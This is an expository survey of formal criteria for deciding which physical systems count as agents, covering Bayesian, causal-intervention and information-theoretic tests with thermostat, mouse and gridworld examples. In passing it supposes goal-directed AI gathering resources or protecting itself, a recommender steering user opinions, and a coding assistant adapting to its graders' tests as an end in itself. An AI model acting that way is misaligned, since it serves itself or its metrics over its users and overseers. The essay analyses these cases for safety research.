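# Disagreement among formal criteria for which physical systems count as agents

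## What a test of agency takes in and what it returns

A test of agency is a formal procedure that takes a description of a physical system and returns a verdict on whether, or how far, that system is an agent. Published tests disagree even about a household thermostat. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) treats it as a borderline case between an agent and a mere device. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) holds that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) rules it out because the way it handles information never changes.

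The tests come from AI safety, causal modelling, theoretical neuroscience, artificial life and information theory, fields that started from different ideas of what an agent is. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) applies the term only to systems that deliberate using a model of the world. It notes that some definitions in artificial intelligence count even thermostats as agents, while some in biology equate agency with self-maintenance.

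People want a formal test of agency for different reasons. In AI safety, the aim is to find goal-directed systems before they do harm. Kenton and colleagues point out that a system that competently pursues a goal may go wrong in conditions its designers did not anticipate, and may gather resources or protect itself because doing so helps with many goals. They add that an AI system can be an agent even if none of its parts is, so inspecting the parts one by one may not reveal it. Researchers studying the origin of life face a similar problem, because things that act on their own behalf appeared somewhere between a pool of reacting chemicals and a bacterium. A test that needs only a description of the dynamics might locate that change. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) counts all living organisms, including bacteria, as agents, and tries to formalise the notion within a chosen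 class of artificial systems. An AI meant to serve human preferences, but given only a physical model of the world, would first have to identify the humans in that model.

### Inputs, outputs, policies and utilities

Most of the tests start from a system that exchanges signals with its surroundings in discrete steps. Orseau and colleagues write x for the input the system receives at each step and y for the output it returns. Each comes from a finite set, and the sequence of input-output pairs so far is the system's history. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) add the restriction that an output cannot depend on inputs the system has not yet received.

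A toy thermostat makes one decision each morning. Its input is "cold" or "warm", its output is "heater on" or "heater off", and the room is cold on half of all mornings. A policy is an input-output rule that gives the probability of each possible output for every history. This thermostat has a sticky relay, so the heater comes on with probability 0.8 on a cold morning and 0.2 on a warm one. Those two probabilities are its whole policy. They would be 1 and 0 for a perfect thermostat, and both 1 for a thermostat with its relay jammed shut. The policy doesn't refer to a purpose. Orseau and colleagues use the term "device" for a system described directly by its input-output rule.

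A utility function represents the purpose by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that better serve the goal under consideration. Suppose the room's utility at noon is 1 if it is comfortable and 0 if it is not, and that it is comfortable exactly when the thermostat has heated a cold room or left a warm one alone. The perfect thermostat then averages 1 a day, the sticky one 0.8 and the jammed one 0.5. A policy is optimal for a utility function when no other policy has higher expected utility. When decisions have consequences over many steps, Orseau and colleagues add up the utilities with a discount, u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + ⋯, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, so that later utilities count for less.

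Calculating an optimal policy from a utility function is a well-defined problem, but inferring a utility function from a policy is not, because a utility function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites this classical result from the literature on inferring goals from behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that requiring a goal for which the observed policy is the only optimal one excludes very little, since every deterministic policy (one that leaves nothing to chance) is uniquely optimal for some goal in some imagined environment. An environment in which any departure from the policy makes success permanently impossible is enough. The jammed thermostat therefore passes the test, because it behaves exactly like an agent that believed switching the heater off even once would make success impossible.

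So the existence of a goal that fits a system cannot distinguish agents from other systems, and a useful test has to add something else. The tests disagree mainly because they add different things.

### Causal models and interventions

One thing a test can bring in is causation. A causal model consists of a set of variables, arrows showing which variable directly affects which, and a rule for each variable that fixes its value, or the probabilities of its values, from the variables with arrows into it. The toy thermostat needs three variables: the morning temperature M, the heater H and the noon temperature N. Arrows run from M to H, from M to N and from H to N. The probability of any combination of values is then the product

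P(M) × P(H given M) × P(N given M and H).

An intervention sets a variable from outside, or changes the rule that governs it, and leaves the other rules unchanged. If someone switches the heater on by hand, the middle factor drops out of the product, because the heater no longer depends on whether the morning is cold. Without an intervention, the morning is cold and the heater is on for 40 per cent of all days, and the morning is warm and the heater is on for 10 per cent. Someone who sees the heater on can therefore infer that the morning was cold with probability 0.8. If they switched it on themselves, they learn nothing about the morning, and the probability stays at 0.5.

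An intervention can also replace a rule, for instance by rewiring the heater so that it cools. Kenton and colleagues give each rule its own variable, called a mechanism variable, so that a model can represent how one rule depends on another. They can then ask whether the system's policy would change if the heater's effect changed and the system could learn of the change. The record of past mornings is not enough to tell.

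### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. The entropy of a variable is the sum of −p log p over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time has 0.72 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. The entropy of a policy is the average uncertainty about the output once the input is known, so the sticky thermostat has 0.72 bits and the perfect one has 0. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses natural logarithms, which turn 1 bit into 0.69 and 0.72 bits into 0.50.

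Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Over many mornings, the sticky thermostat's heater is on half the time, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is on. Knowing the morning temperature reduces this to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information between temperature and heater is 0.28 bits. It is 1 bit for the perfect thermostat and zero for the jammed one. Mutual information is symmetric, meaning the heater carries as much information about the temperature as the temperature does about the heater, so it does not show which acts on the other. A test that depends on the direction must also use a causal model or the order of events in time.

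### Dennett's two stances

Several of the tests try to formalize an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971). Taking the physical stance towards a system means predicting its behavior from its physical constitution and the laws of physics, which works well for a rock sliding down a slope, the example in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes a thermostat this way. It turned on the heating because it noticed that the room was colder than 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and believed that it could warm the room by closing the switch. (Dennett also described a design stance, which involves predicting a thing's behavior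 from what it is built to do, but Orseau and colleagues leave it aside.) Which stance is more useful depends on the system. Orseau and colleagues remark that saying a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" still leaves its parabolic path to be explained, which Newton's laws do directly. But for the network that chooses moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo, a mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

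### Four respects in which the tests differ

Most disagreements among the tests come from differences in the data they use, what the user must supply beforehand, what they compare the system with, and the form of the verdict.

The only data Orseau and colleagues need is one record of a system's inputs and outputs. McGregor and colleagues assume the full policy is known, meaning how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs over any number of trials. Kenton and colleagues need to know how the system behaves under intervention, and they illustrate why with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Judged only by what it does, the rock is excellent at reducing water flow. But the rock would stay the same if the pipe were widened, whereas a firm that sets its price for profit would probably change that price if its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm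 learned of it.

Other tests depend on a system's internal workings. Kagan and colleagues argue that outward behaviour can mimic agency, and they classify systems by whether they have memory and whether their rule for transforming inputs changes with their own activity. Researchers who use the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, interpret a system's internal states as beliefs. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, make the general objection that predicting a system from outside doesn't explain the mechanism that starts its actions. This objection is fair if the goal is explanation, but it has less force if the goal is to flag a dangerous system whose mechanism nobody can yet interpret. MacDermott and colleagues gave roughly this reason in 2024 for relying on behaviour, though they granted that methods that examine mechanisms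 could have advantages.

A last group of tests uses only the physical dynamics, with no inputs or outputs marked. Kenton and colleagues quote a definition of this sort by Alex Flint, which counts any part of the world as an optimising system if it reliably moves toward one of a few target states. They object that the definition does not specify which part is the agent and which is its environment.

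Flint's definition leaves that division open, and many other tests require the user to make it in advance. Orseau and colleagues simply assume a clearly identified system. Abel and colleagues list four commitments that have to be in place before anyone can decide whether a thermostat is an agent:

- a boundary between the system and its surroundings
- a reference, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system is the source of its own actions
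- a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones
- a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation

The choice of variables alone can determine a test's result. MacDermott and colleagues show that if the user allows goals defined over a system's own outputs, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little. If the user leaves out the variable that the system is steering, the score can be misleadingly low. The result also depends on the hypothesis class, the set of goals or rules that the test may consider. In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, this set contained four goals, one for each coloured balloon on a grid, so it would not have included the goal of a system heading steadily for an empty corner.

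Abel and colleagues call all these commitments arbitrary and conclude that agency is always relative to them. They acknowledge that their argument is informal, and "arbitrary" is too strong a word for what it establishes. Having to choose does not make every option equally good, and they themselves propose ranking the options by how well each helps to predict or explain. The argument does imply that two tests with different commitments can give different answers about whether a system is an agent without contradicting each other.

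The tests also differ in what they compare a goal with, if anything. Orseau and colleagues test whether a goal accounts for the record better than a device, meaning a direct input-output rule. MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts the outputs than a uniformly random guess. The two tests can disagree even in a very simple case. MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that makes one choice, left or right, and always walks towards the cheese. The mouse gets the top score on their test because the goal "get the cheese" predicts its choice as well as any hypothesis could. The same goal gains next to nothing over a device, because the rule "go to the side where the cheese is" is just as short. Kenton and colleagues criticise the comparison with devices for this reason, since with so few possible behaviours no goal can compress a description that is already tiny. McGregor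 and colleagues make no comparison. They work out which goals and beliefs an observer could consistently attribute to a system, and they count it as a limitation that their framework does not yet provide a way to tell which of these attributions is better.

Finally, the tests return different kinds of verdict. Kenton and colleagues return a yes or no, together with a diagram that marks which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them. Orseau and colleagues return a probability. MacDermott and colleagues return a degree, between zero and a maximum that rises with the size of the problem (0.69 for one two-way choice, 6.9 for ten). Kagan and colleagues offer only a necessary condition, so their test can only rule systems out. These outputs do not convert into one another. A probability of 0.5 from Orseau and colleagues means that the record supports the two descriptions equally,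 not that the system is half an agent. A score of 0.69 from MacDermott and colleagues is the maximum for the mouse with one choice but a tenth of the maximum for a mouse with ten, so the same score can reflect perfect pursuit of a goal or behaviour close to random.

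## Comparing an agent description with a device description by Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues describe a system in two ways, as a device and as an agent that pursues some goal with occasional mistakes, and calculate how well each description predicts the system's recorded outputs. They then use Bayes' rule to convert these results into a probability that the system is an agent. The method requires little data but many assumptions.

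### From two mixtures to one probability

Nobody knows in advance which rule a device follows, so Orseau and colleagues average over a whole set of rules. Each rule d has a weight w_d, fixed before anyone looks at the record, and the weights add up to 1. If d(y given x) is the probability that the rule assigns to the recorded outputs y, given the recorded inputs x, the device mixture is

M_d = Σ w_d × d(y given x).

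A mixture never predicts much worse than its best member. If one rule with a weight of 1/1000 predicts every output with certainty, M_d stays at or above 1/1000 no matter how long the record gets, while the probability under random guessing shrinks with every step.

The agent mixture takes more work, because a goal doesn't assign probabilities to outputs until someone works out how to pursue it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that finds good actions for a given utility function. Inverse reinforcement learning goes backwards, from observed actions to a utility function that would explain them. Orseau and colleagues use a Bayesian form of it:

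1. Choose a utility function u from the hypothesis class, and a model of the environment that gives the probability of each next input after any history.
2. At every step of the record, calculate the expected discounted utility of each possible action, assuming optimal actions from then on. The actions with the highest value are the best actions for u.
3. Suppose that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε, choosing evenly among ties, and takes one of the other actions with probability ε. This is an epsilon-greedy policy.
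4. Multiply together the probabilities of the actions the system actually took, and average the result over the possible values of ε. This gives π_u(y given x), the likelihood of the record under the goal u.
5. Average over the goals, with a weight w_u for each.

The result is the agent mixture, M_g = Σ w_u × π_u(y given x).

Without the allowance for error in step 3, a single wrong move would reduce a goal's likelihood to zero. But the epsilon-greedy model is crude because it gives a disastrous mistake the same probability as a trivial one. MacDermott and colleagues list this as a difference from their own test, which derives its model of imperfect behaviour from the principle of maximum entropy, so that worse mistakes are less likely.

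Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures a prior probability of ½ each. The priors cancel, and Bayes' rule gives

P(agent given the record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

If the record had a probability of 0.03 under the goals and 0.01 under the rules, the system would be an agent with probability 0.75.

The formula assumes that exactly one of the mixtures accounts for the record. McGregor and colleagues instead view a mechanism and a goal as compatible explanations of the same behaviour. If they are right, the posterior still measures how much better goals predict behaviour than rules do, but there is no hidden fact about the system for it to estimate.

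### The formulas in the gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a small grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A triangle moved up, down, left or right along a route chosen by the experimenter. Each record therefore illustrates a type of behaviour, and there was no independent fact about the triangle against which to check the test's result.

A device's next move can depend on the kind of cell in front of it (wall, empty, or one of the four colours) and on its own last move. That makes 24 contexts and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. Averaging over all of these and their noisy versions sounds hopeless, but there is a closed form. Suppose the system has been in a context T times and responded with the four moves T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄ times. If every probability distribution over the four moves has equal weight, the context contributes a factor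 of

3! × T₁! × T₂! × T₃! × T₄! / (T + 3)!

and M_d is the product of these factors over all the contexts. The same number comes from predicting one move at a time: the probability of a move is one more than the number of times it has followed this context, divided by four more than the number of visits. It is 1/4 on the first visit, 2/5 after one identical response and 11/14 after ten. So the device mixture predicts well when a few contexts keep recurring and the system keeps responding to them in the same way.

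On the agent side there are four goals, one for each balloon, with a weight of ¼ each. The utility is 1 for reaching the balloon and 0 everywhere else. Let T now be the length of the whole record, T⁺ the number of steps on which the system made a best move for the goal u, and b the number of equally good best moves at a given step. The likelihood π_u is the product of

- 1/b for every best move
- 1/(4 − b) for every other move
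- 1/(T + 1)
- 1/C(T, T⁺), where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways of choosing T⁺ steps out of T.

The last two factors come from averaging over every error rate from 0 to 1 with equal weight:

∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^(T⁺) × ε^(T − T⁺) dε = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)].

For a ten-move route with a single best move at each step, the likelihood of the moves given the goal is 1/11 if the system makes the best move every time and 1/330 if it makes one mistake. Random guessing would give the same ten moves a probability of about one in a million, so a goal can still predict the moves well when the system makes a fair number of mistakes.

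### Results on six routes

The table gives the negative log likelihood of each route, −ln M_d for devices and −ln M_g for agents. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. Guessing at random adds ln 4, or 1.39, per move.

| Route | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
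| 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The circling triangle is the clearest case of a device. It keeps returning to the same few contexts and does the same thing in each. The four goal hypotheses predict its moves worse than random guessing, which would have a total log loss of 34.7 over 25 steps.

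On the straight run to the magenta balloon, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. On the clumsy route to the blue balloon, they are nearly 100,000 to 1. If the triangle never bumped into a wall on that route, 51 of its 66 moves took it nearer to the balloon and 15 took it further away. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the detours. The log odds also accumulate over the steps, so a long, mediocre run can give higher odds of an agent than a short, perfect one. A high posterior therefore indicates strong evidence that the system has a goal, but does not measure how well the system pursues it.

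Orseau and colleagues concede that it is tempting to describe the wall-following triangle as wanting to avoid walls. That goal was not among the four tested, so the test compared the turning rule only with the desire for a balloon. Adding the goal would probably not have changed the outcome. Away from the walls, every move serves it equally well, so it predicts the triangle's moves there no better than guessing, whereas the rule "keep going, and turn right at a wall" predicts each move.

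In the route with a change of goal, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The figure of 30.30 is for agents that can switch goals, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. For agents that keep a single goal throughout, the figure is 92.14, and the test would classify the same triangle as a device with near certainty. The choice of hypothesis class therefore reverses the verdict here, which bears on a question that Baltieri (2023) describes as unclear in the lecture slides *First-principles definitions of agents*: whether different choices of goals and predictors would influence the results. Allowing for switches adds at most ln(t + 1) to the total for a system that never switches, or 4.6 after 100 steps. Leaving them out can add much more for a system that does switch, and people often change their minds in the middle of a route.

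Another of Baltieri's doubts is about behaviour that no description can compress, and the random route is an example. Both mixtures predict it slightly worse than guessing, which has a negative log-likelihood of 138.6 nats over 100 moves. The posterior for a device is still 0.92, partly because the triangle happened to go right all four times it faced a wall after an upward move. The device formula gives those four moves a probability of 1/35, compared with 1/256 from guessing. The posteriors of the two candidates must sum to 1 even if neither predicts better than guessing, so anyone using the test should look at the likelihoods as well.

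All six verdicts probably match what most people would say about the routes, though Orseau and colleagues did not check this against human judgements. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that the only trials were in small gridworlds. The calculation requires an optimal policy for every goal, which is easy to find for four balloons on a grid but very hard for most goals in the real world.

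### Policies too small to compress, and rocks that fit by accident

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. One is that when the mouse chooses just once between left and right, its policy is already too short for any goal to compress. If the gridworld's formulas are adapted to two possible moves, with cheese as the only goal, both mixtures give the mouse's choice a probability of ½, so the posterior probability of the agent description is 0.5 even though the mouse went to the cheese.

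A defender can reply that 0.5 is the right answer after one observation. MacDermott and colleagues similarly interpret their score as an amount of evidence, and note that a larger decision problem offers more opportunity to see it. Suppose the mouse faces the choice 100 times, with the cheese on each side 50 times, and always goes to the cheese. The goal description gives this record a probability of 1/101. The device mixture estimates the response to each side separately, so it gives the record a probability of 1/51 × 1/51, or 1/2601. The posterior for the goal description rises to 0.96, so repetition seems to answer the objection.

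But the gain comes from a device mixture that treats the two sides as unrelated. Suppose half of the device weight goes to the rule "go to the side where the cheese is", with an unknown error rate. That rule makes the same predictions as the goal, so the posterior probability of the goal description can never exceed two-thirds, however many trials are run. This is the objection of Kenton and colleagues in Bayesian form. When a short rule and a goal make the same predictions, more data of the same kind cannot separate them, and the verdict depends on the prior weights. I see no reply that rescues the test for tasks of this size. Its defender has to use larger tasks, where the shortest rule that matches the goal is long.

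Under the same formulas, a mouse that ran away from the cheese 100 times out of 100 would also score 0.96 as an agent that wants cheese, because the average over error rates runs all the way to ε = 1. MacDermott and colleagues accept the equivalent result for their own measure, arguing that doing as badly as possible is no more likely to be an accident than doing as well as possible.

The other objection of Kenton and colleagues is that the test considers only what a system actually does, so it may count a rock that blocks a pipe as an agent. Suppose the rock could stay or move, and has stayed on all 100 occasions. The goal "reduce the flow" gives this record a probability of 1/101. If the rock has no inputs, the device mixture gives the same probability, and the posterior stays at 0.5, which favors neither description. But if the user lists day and night as an input, with 50 occasions of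 each, the device mixture has to learn "stay" separately for day and night. Its likelihood falls to 1/2601, and the rock scores 0.96, the same as the mouse.

Adding an irrelevant input should not make a rock count as an agent. The obvious fix is to give some of the device description's weight to rules that ignore their inputs. Giving them half would keep the rock's probability of being an agent at two-thirds or below. A defender can add that luck becomes a less plausible explanation as behaviour becomes more varied. A rock can fit one pipe by luck, but a system is unlikely to take the shortest way to a balloon from hundreds of starting points by luck.

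This reply covers luck, but not a system that would keep acting the same way even if its actions stopped serving the goal. Orseau and colleagues count such systems as agents, including AlphaGo's move-choosing network. Kenton and colleagues would generally not count a trained network whose weights no longer change. Bayes' rule could accommodate their concern, because the record can include occasions on which someone has widened the pipe. The agent description then predicts that the system will shift, and the device description predicts that it will stay. But someone would have to run that experiment, and the test would lose its main convenience, that it needs only a record of ordinary behaviour.

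### What the user has to supply

Applying the Bayesian test requires first separating a candidate system from the rest of the universe. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) cite the test as a quantitative way to compare Dennett's stances, but propose checking instead whether a system's internal states can consistently represent beliefs that guide optimal actions. They point out that both approaches require this separation and, like Orseau and colleagues, assume it has already been made.

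The boundary also fixes which inputs a device can respond to, and in the gridworld the agent and device descriptions used different information. The best moves for a goal depend on the triangle's position on a full map, but a device's move depends only on the cell ahead and the last move. Some of the agents' advantage on the routes to the balloons may therefore come from the map. Adding position to the device's table of contexts would not make the comparison fair, because on a route that never visits the same cell twice, every context would be new and the table's predictions would be no better than chance. A short rule such as "go right as far as the ninth column, then up" might predict the route as well as a goal does, but the device mixture doesn't include rules of that form.

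The comparison also requires a set of possible goals, which can be too small, as it was for the triangle that switched goals, or too large. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some goal in some environment, and they present this theorem as a challenge to this Bayesian approach in particular. The gridworld avoids the problem by fixing the map and allowing only four goals. With a richer set, contrived goals such as "do exactly this or fail forever" would need very small weights. That seems reasonable, since describing such a goal requires describing the whole policy, which takes at least as long as the corresponding device description.

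Goals also come at different levels of detail. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness indicates only the fit between a formal model and a system. This is compatible with the view of Orseau and colleagues, who call their probability subjective and their definition relative. A poor fit is still informative. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a grid with no cheese in it, where every route is equally good for getting cheese and wandering looks the same as searching. Under the agent formula, a goal of that kind predicts no better than guessing, so the mouse's wandering is not evidence that it wants cheese.

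Xu and Rivera draw reward functions at random instead of listing goals. They train a classifier to estimate how much more likely a policy is to come from near-optimal pursuit of a random reward function than from a uniform draw over all policies. In worlds with ten states and four actions, the most informative feature was whether the policy ever stayed where it was. The uniform draw is easier to compute than a device mixture, but it makes every policy equally likely, so a simple rule such as following the walls is no more likely than a complicated one. Xu and Rivera find the device mixture more elegant.

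Finally, the user must supply priors. Someone who initially thought that one system in ten thousand was an agent would put the probability of agency at about 9 per cent after the straight run to the balloon, and at about 91 per cent after the clumsy one. The weights within each mixture are harder to justify than the even split between the mixtures. Orseau and colleagues suggest several, including one that covers every computable device and gives shorter programs more weight. They also consider penalising devices for computing time, but note that almost everything might then look like an agent, because agent descriptions would not be penalised for the time spent planning. To counter this, they propose doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. They don't derive the factor of two, and a different factor would change the boundary between agents and devices.

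## Finding agents by changing what their actions cause

Kenton and colleagues consider a system an agent if it would adopt a different policy on learning that its actions affected the world differently. Their test relies on experiments because someone couldn't tell from a record of ordinary behaviour whether a rock just happens to fit a pipe or a system would respond if the pipe were widened. The user supplies a list of variables and the results of interventions on them, and the test produces a causal diagram with the decisions and goals marked.

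### The mouse on ice

The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy. Its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

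The ordinary causal graph has two arrows, D → X → U, and nothing in it shows that D is a choice. A ball that rolls off a ledge to the left or the right would have the same graph. But the mouse has a reason to go right. If it does, it gets the cheese either by staying on course when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left, so its chance is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

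If it goes left, its chance is 0.30.

To represent this reason, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of the three ordinary variables. The mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism of X is p, and the mechanism of U is q. Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that learns of the change starts going left. The graph therefore gets an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. Changing the ice so that p = 0.25 has the same effect, so the graph also gets an arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D. If the experimenter made both changes at once, going right would still be best and the mouse would keep doing it, so the procedure has to vary one mechanism at a time.

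The mouse can learn of a change only if the change lasts, so Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the ice repeatedly. An intervention on a mechanism applies to every trial, and the experimenter records the mouse's rule once the rule stops changing. Removing the cheese on a single trial intervenes on an ordinary variable, and the mouse still goes right.

### From experiments to decisions and goals

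The procedure starts with no labels on the variables. It has four steps:

1. Find the arrows. For every ordered pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, vary the first and see whether the second changes. If it does for any setting of the others, draw an arrow. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out discovery. The mouse's six variables make 30 ordered pairs.
2. Take each arrow that runs from the mechanism of one variable, W, to the mechanism of another, V. Make everything that W directly affects stop depending on W, and let the system learn of this. If V's rule still responds to changes in W's mechanism, W matters for its own sake.
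3. Undo that, and make everything that V directly affects stop depending on V. If V's rule still responds to changes in W's mechanism, the response has nothing to do with what V brings about, so discard the arrow.
4. Wherever an arrow passes both checks, label V a decision and W a utility. All remaining variables are chance variables.

For the mouse, step 2 removes the arrow from the ice. The mouse's position matters to it only as a means to the cheese, so if the cheese is equally easy to get from either square, the mouse stops adapting to changes in p. The arrow from the mechanism of U remains, because U affects nothing else in the model. That arrow also passes step 3, because if the mouse's choice no longer affected its position, the mouse would have no reason to switch sides when the cheese moved. The procedure therefore labels D a decision and U the utility it serves.

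Step 3 matters because many things change when their surroundings change. A valve might corrode faster, and so open wider, when more water flows through the pipe. But it would corrode just as fast if its opening made no difference to the flow, so the procedure doesn't count its opening as a decision.

Leave-one-out discovery has to try the other variables at every combination of values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist, but these usually require further assumptions. The labels also depend on which variables the user includes in the model.

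### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true diagram if five assumptions hold. In plain words:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions and utilities form a single group linked by cause and effect, and no two agents' groups are connected in this way.
2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent adopts the best decision rule for every situation it could face, given what the other agents do.
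3. When several rules are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
4. Only decision rules change for the sake of their consequences.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as restrictive and the others as more benign. The first assumption excludes agents that share a goal. It also excludes decisions that benefit their maker only because others learn the rule behind them and adjust. For example, a manager's bonus scheme might benefit the manager only once the staff have worked out how to earn a bonus. The procedure would label the manager's decision a chance variable and fail to identify the manager as an agent.

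Calling the second assumption "benign" seems generous. If the ice changed so that p fell from 0.75 to 0.45, the mouse would have a 54 per cent chance of cheese going left and 46 per cent going right. A perfect optimiser would switch, but a real mouse might never notice. This matters less in practice because Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the procedure finds a decision, at the risk of some false alarms. The model must include the utility or a variable on the causal path to it, that variable must matter enough to shape behaviour, and some available intervention must change the best policy in a way the system can respond to. A mouse that often makes mistakes can meet all these conditions.

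The fifth assumption is much harder to meet outside a simulation. It requires ice that always sends the mouse the wrong way, and cheese that is always in the square where the mouse isn't. Nobody can make equivalent changes to a government, so for large systems the procedure becomes a thought experiment, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a legitimate use. The system also has to learn of each change. People can simply be told, but if an unfamiliar system doesn't adapt, the experimenter may not know whether it lacks a goal or lacks the information, so a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one.

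The fourth assumption matters most for what the theorem establishes. If only decision rules change for the sake of their consequences, then finding whatever changes this way means finding the decisions. The theorem shows that the experiments identify these changes correctly, but it assumes that such changes indicate an agent. Support for that assumption has to come from how well the definition handles particular cases.

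### Frozen policies and the processes that made them

Trained networks are the hardest of these cases. Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning to train a network to play a game in which the prize is on the right, and then stop the training. If someone now reverses the controls, the network fails the test because it keeps pressing "right", which moves its character to the left. If someone had reversed the controls before training, the network would have learned to press "left", so the training process passes. Kenton and colleagues accept this result, as they do for a thermostat and its designers, and conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

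The same reasoning separates a stopper that a plumber carved to fit a pipe from a rock of the same shape that rolled into place in a landslide. Neither object would adapt to a wider pipe. But if the pipe had been wider from the start, the plumber would have carved a bigger stopper, while the same rock would have rolled down. Someone who can examine only the objects as they are now cannot tell them apart in this way.

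A frozen network judged not to be an agent may still steer competently towards the prize and do harm on the way, so the verdict doesn't establish that the network is safe. Kenton and colleagues say that when the purpose is to detect goal-directed behaviour, the relevant system often includes the creation process (here, training). Including it raises two problems. Each experiment on the training process requires a new training run, and the goal of the process may differ from what the network learned to do. If the prize was on the right in every training game, the network may have learned simply to go right. Testing the training process would still identify the prize as the goal, which would poorly predict what the network does when the prize is on the left.

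An ordinary diagram of a system can miss some of its influence by leaving out the system's history. Kenton and colleagues re-examine a proposal for content recommenders that rewards the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. The model describes the user's original opinions, so the recommender should gain nothing by making those opinions more extreme. But the original diagram leaves out where the model came from. Suppose engineers fitted it to past data on clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the data would be different, and so would the predicted clicks and the recommender's policy. By the adaptation test, the system is then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

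### Language models that adapt within a conversation

A language model in use usually has fixed weights, like the game-playing network, but its behavior can change during a conversation. Suppose a coding assistant learns from an error message that the usual copy command deletes files on this machine, and it stops using the command. One could describe this as a fixed policy responding to a new input, since the function from the whole conversation to the next output has not changed. But the assistant's rule for choosing commands on this machine has changed, so one could also say that it has adapted its policy.

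Kenton and colleagues' treatment of a much simpler program favours the second description. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoffs and uses past payoffs to guide later choices. Although its code can stay the same throughout, Kenton and colleagues treat its rule for the second round as a mechanism that depends on what happened in the first. They then drop the first round's choice and payoff from the diagram and merge the mechanisms of the two rounds. The resulting diagram has an arrow from the payoff mechanism to the choice mechanism, and the procedure labels the choice a decision and the payoff a utility.

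If fixed code that reads its own history can pass, so can a language model with fixed weights that reads its own conversation. This is consistent with Kenton and colleagues' remark about frozen policies, which says only that a learned policy "in general" won't adapt. The game-playing network fails because it hasn't learned to use its inputs to correct for reversed controls.

This criterion is easy to meet, however, because a single suitable response is enough. Experiments that separate ends from means would reveal more. Suppose a coding assistant rewrites its code whenever someone changes the automated tests that grade it. An experimenter could arrange that the test results no longer affect whether the user accepts the code, and let the assistant find this out. If it then stopped adapting to the tests, passing them was a means to the user's approval. If it kept adapting, passing them was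 a goal in itself, at least within the variables of the causal model. The result could vary with the instructions at the start of the conversation, so it would apply to the assistant together with those instructions. If the experimenter only tells the assistant about the change, the result also depends on whether the assistant believes it.

### Does adaptation require a model of the world?

Adapting without retraining seems to require knowing how the world works. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider a decision-making system that is told how its environment has changed and has to do well without further training. The changes are interventions that set, shift or scramble a variable, or random mixtures of these.

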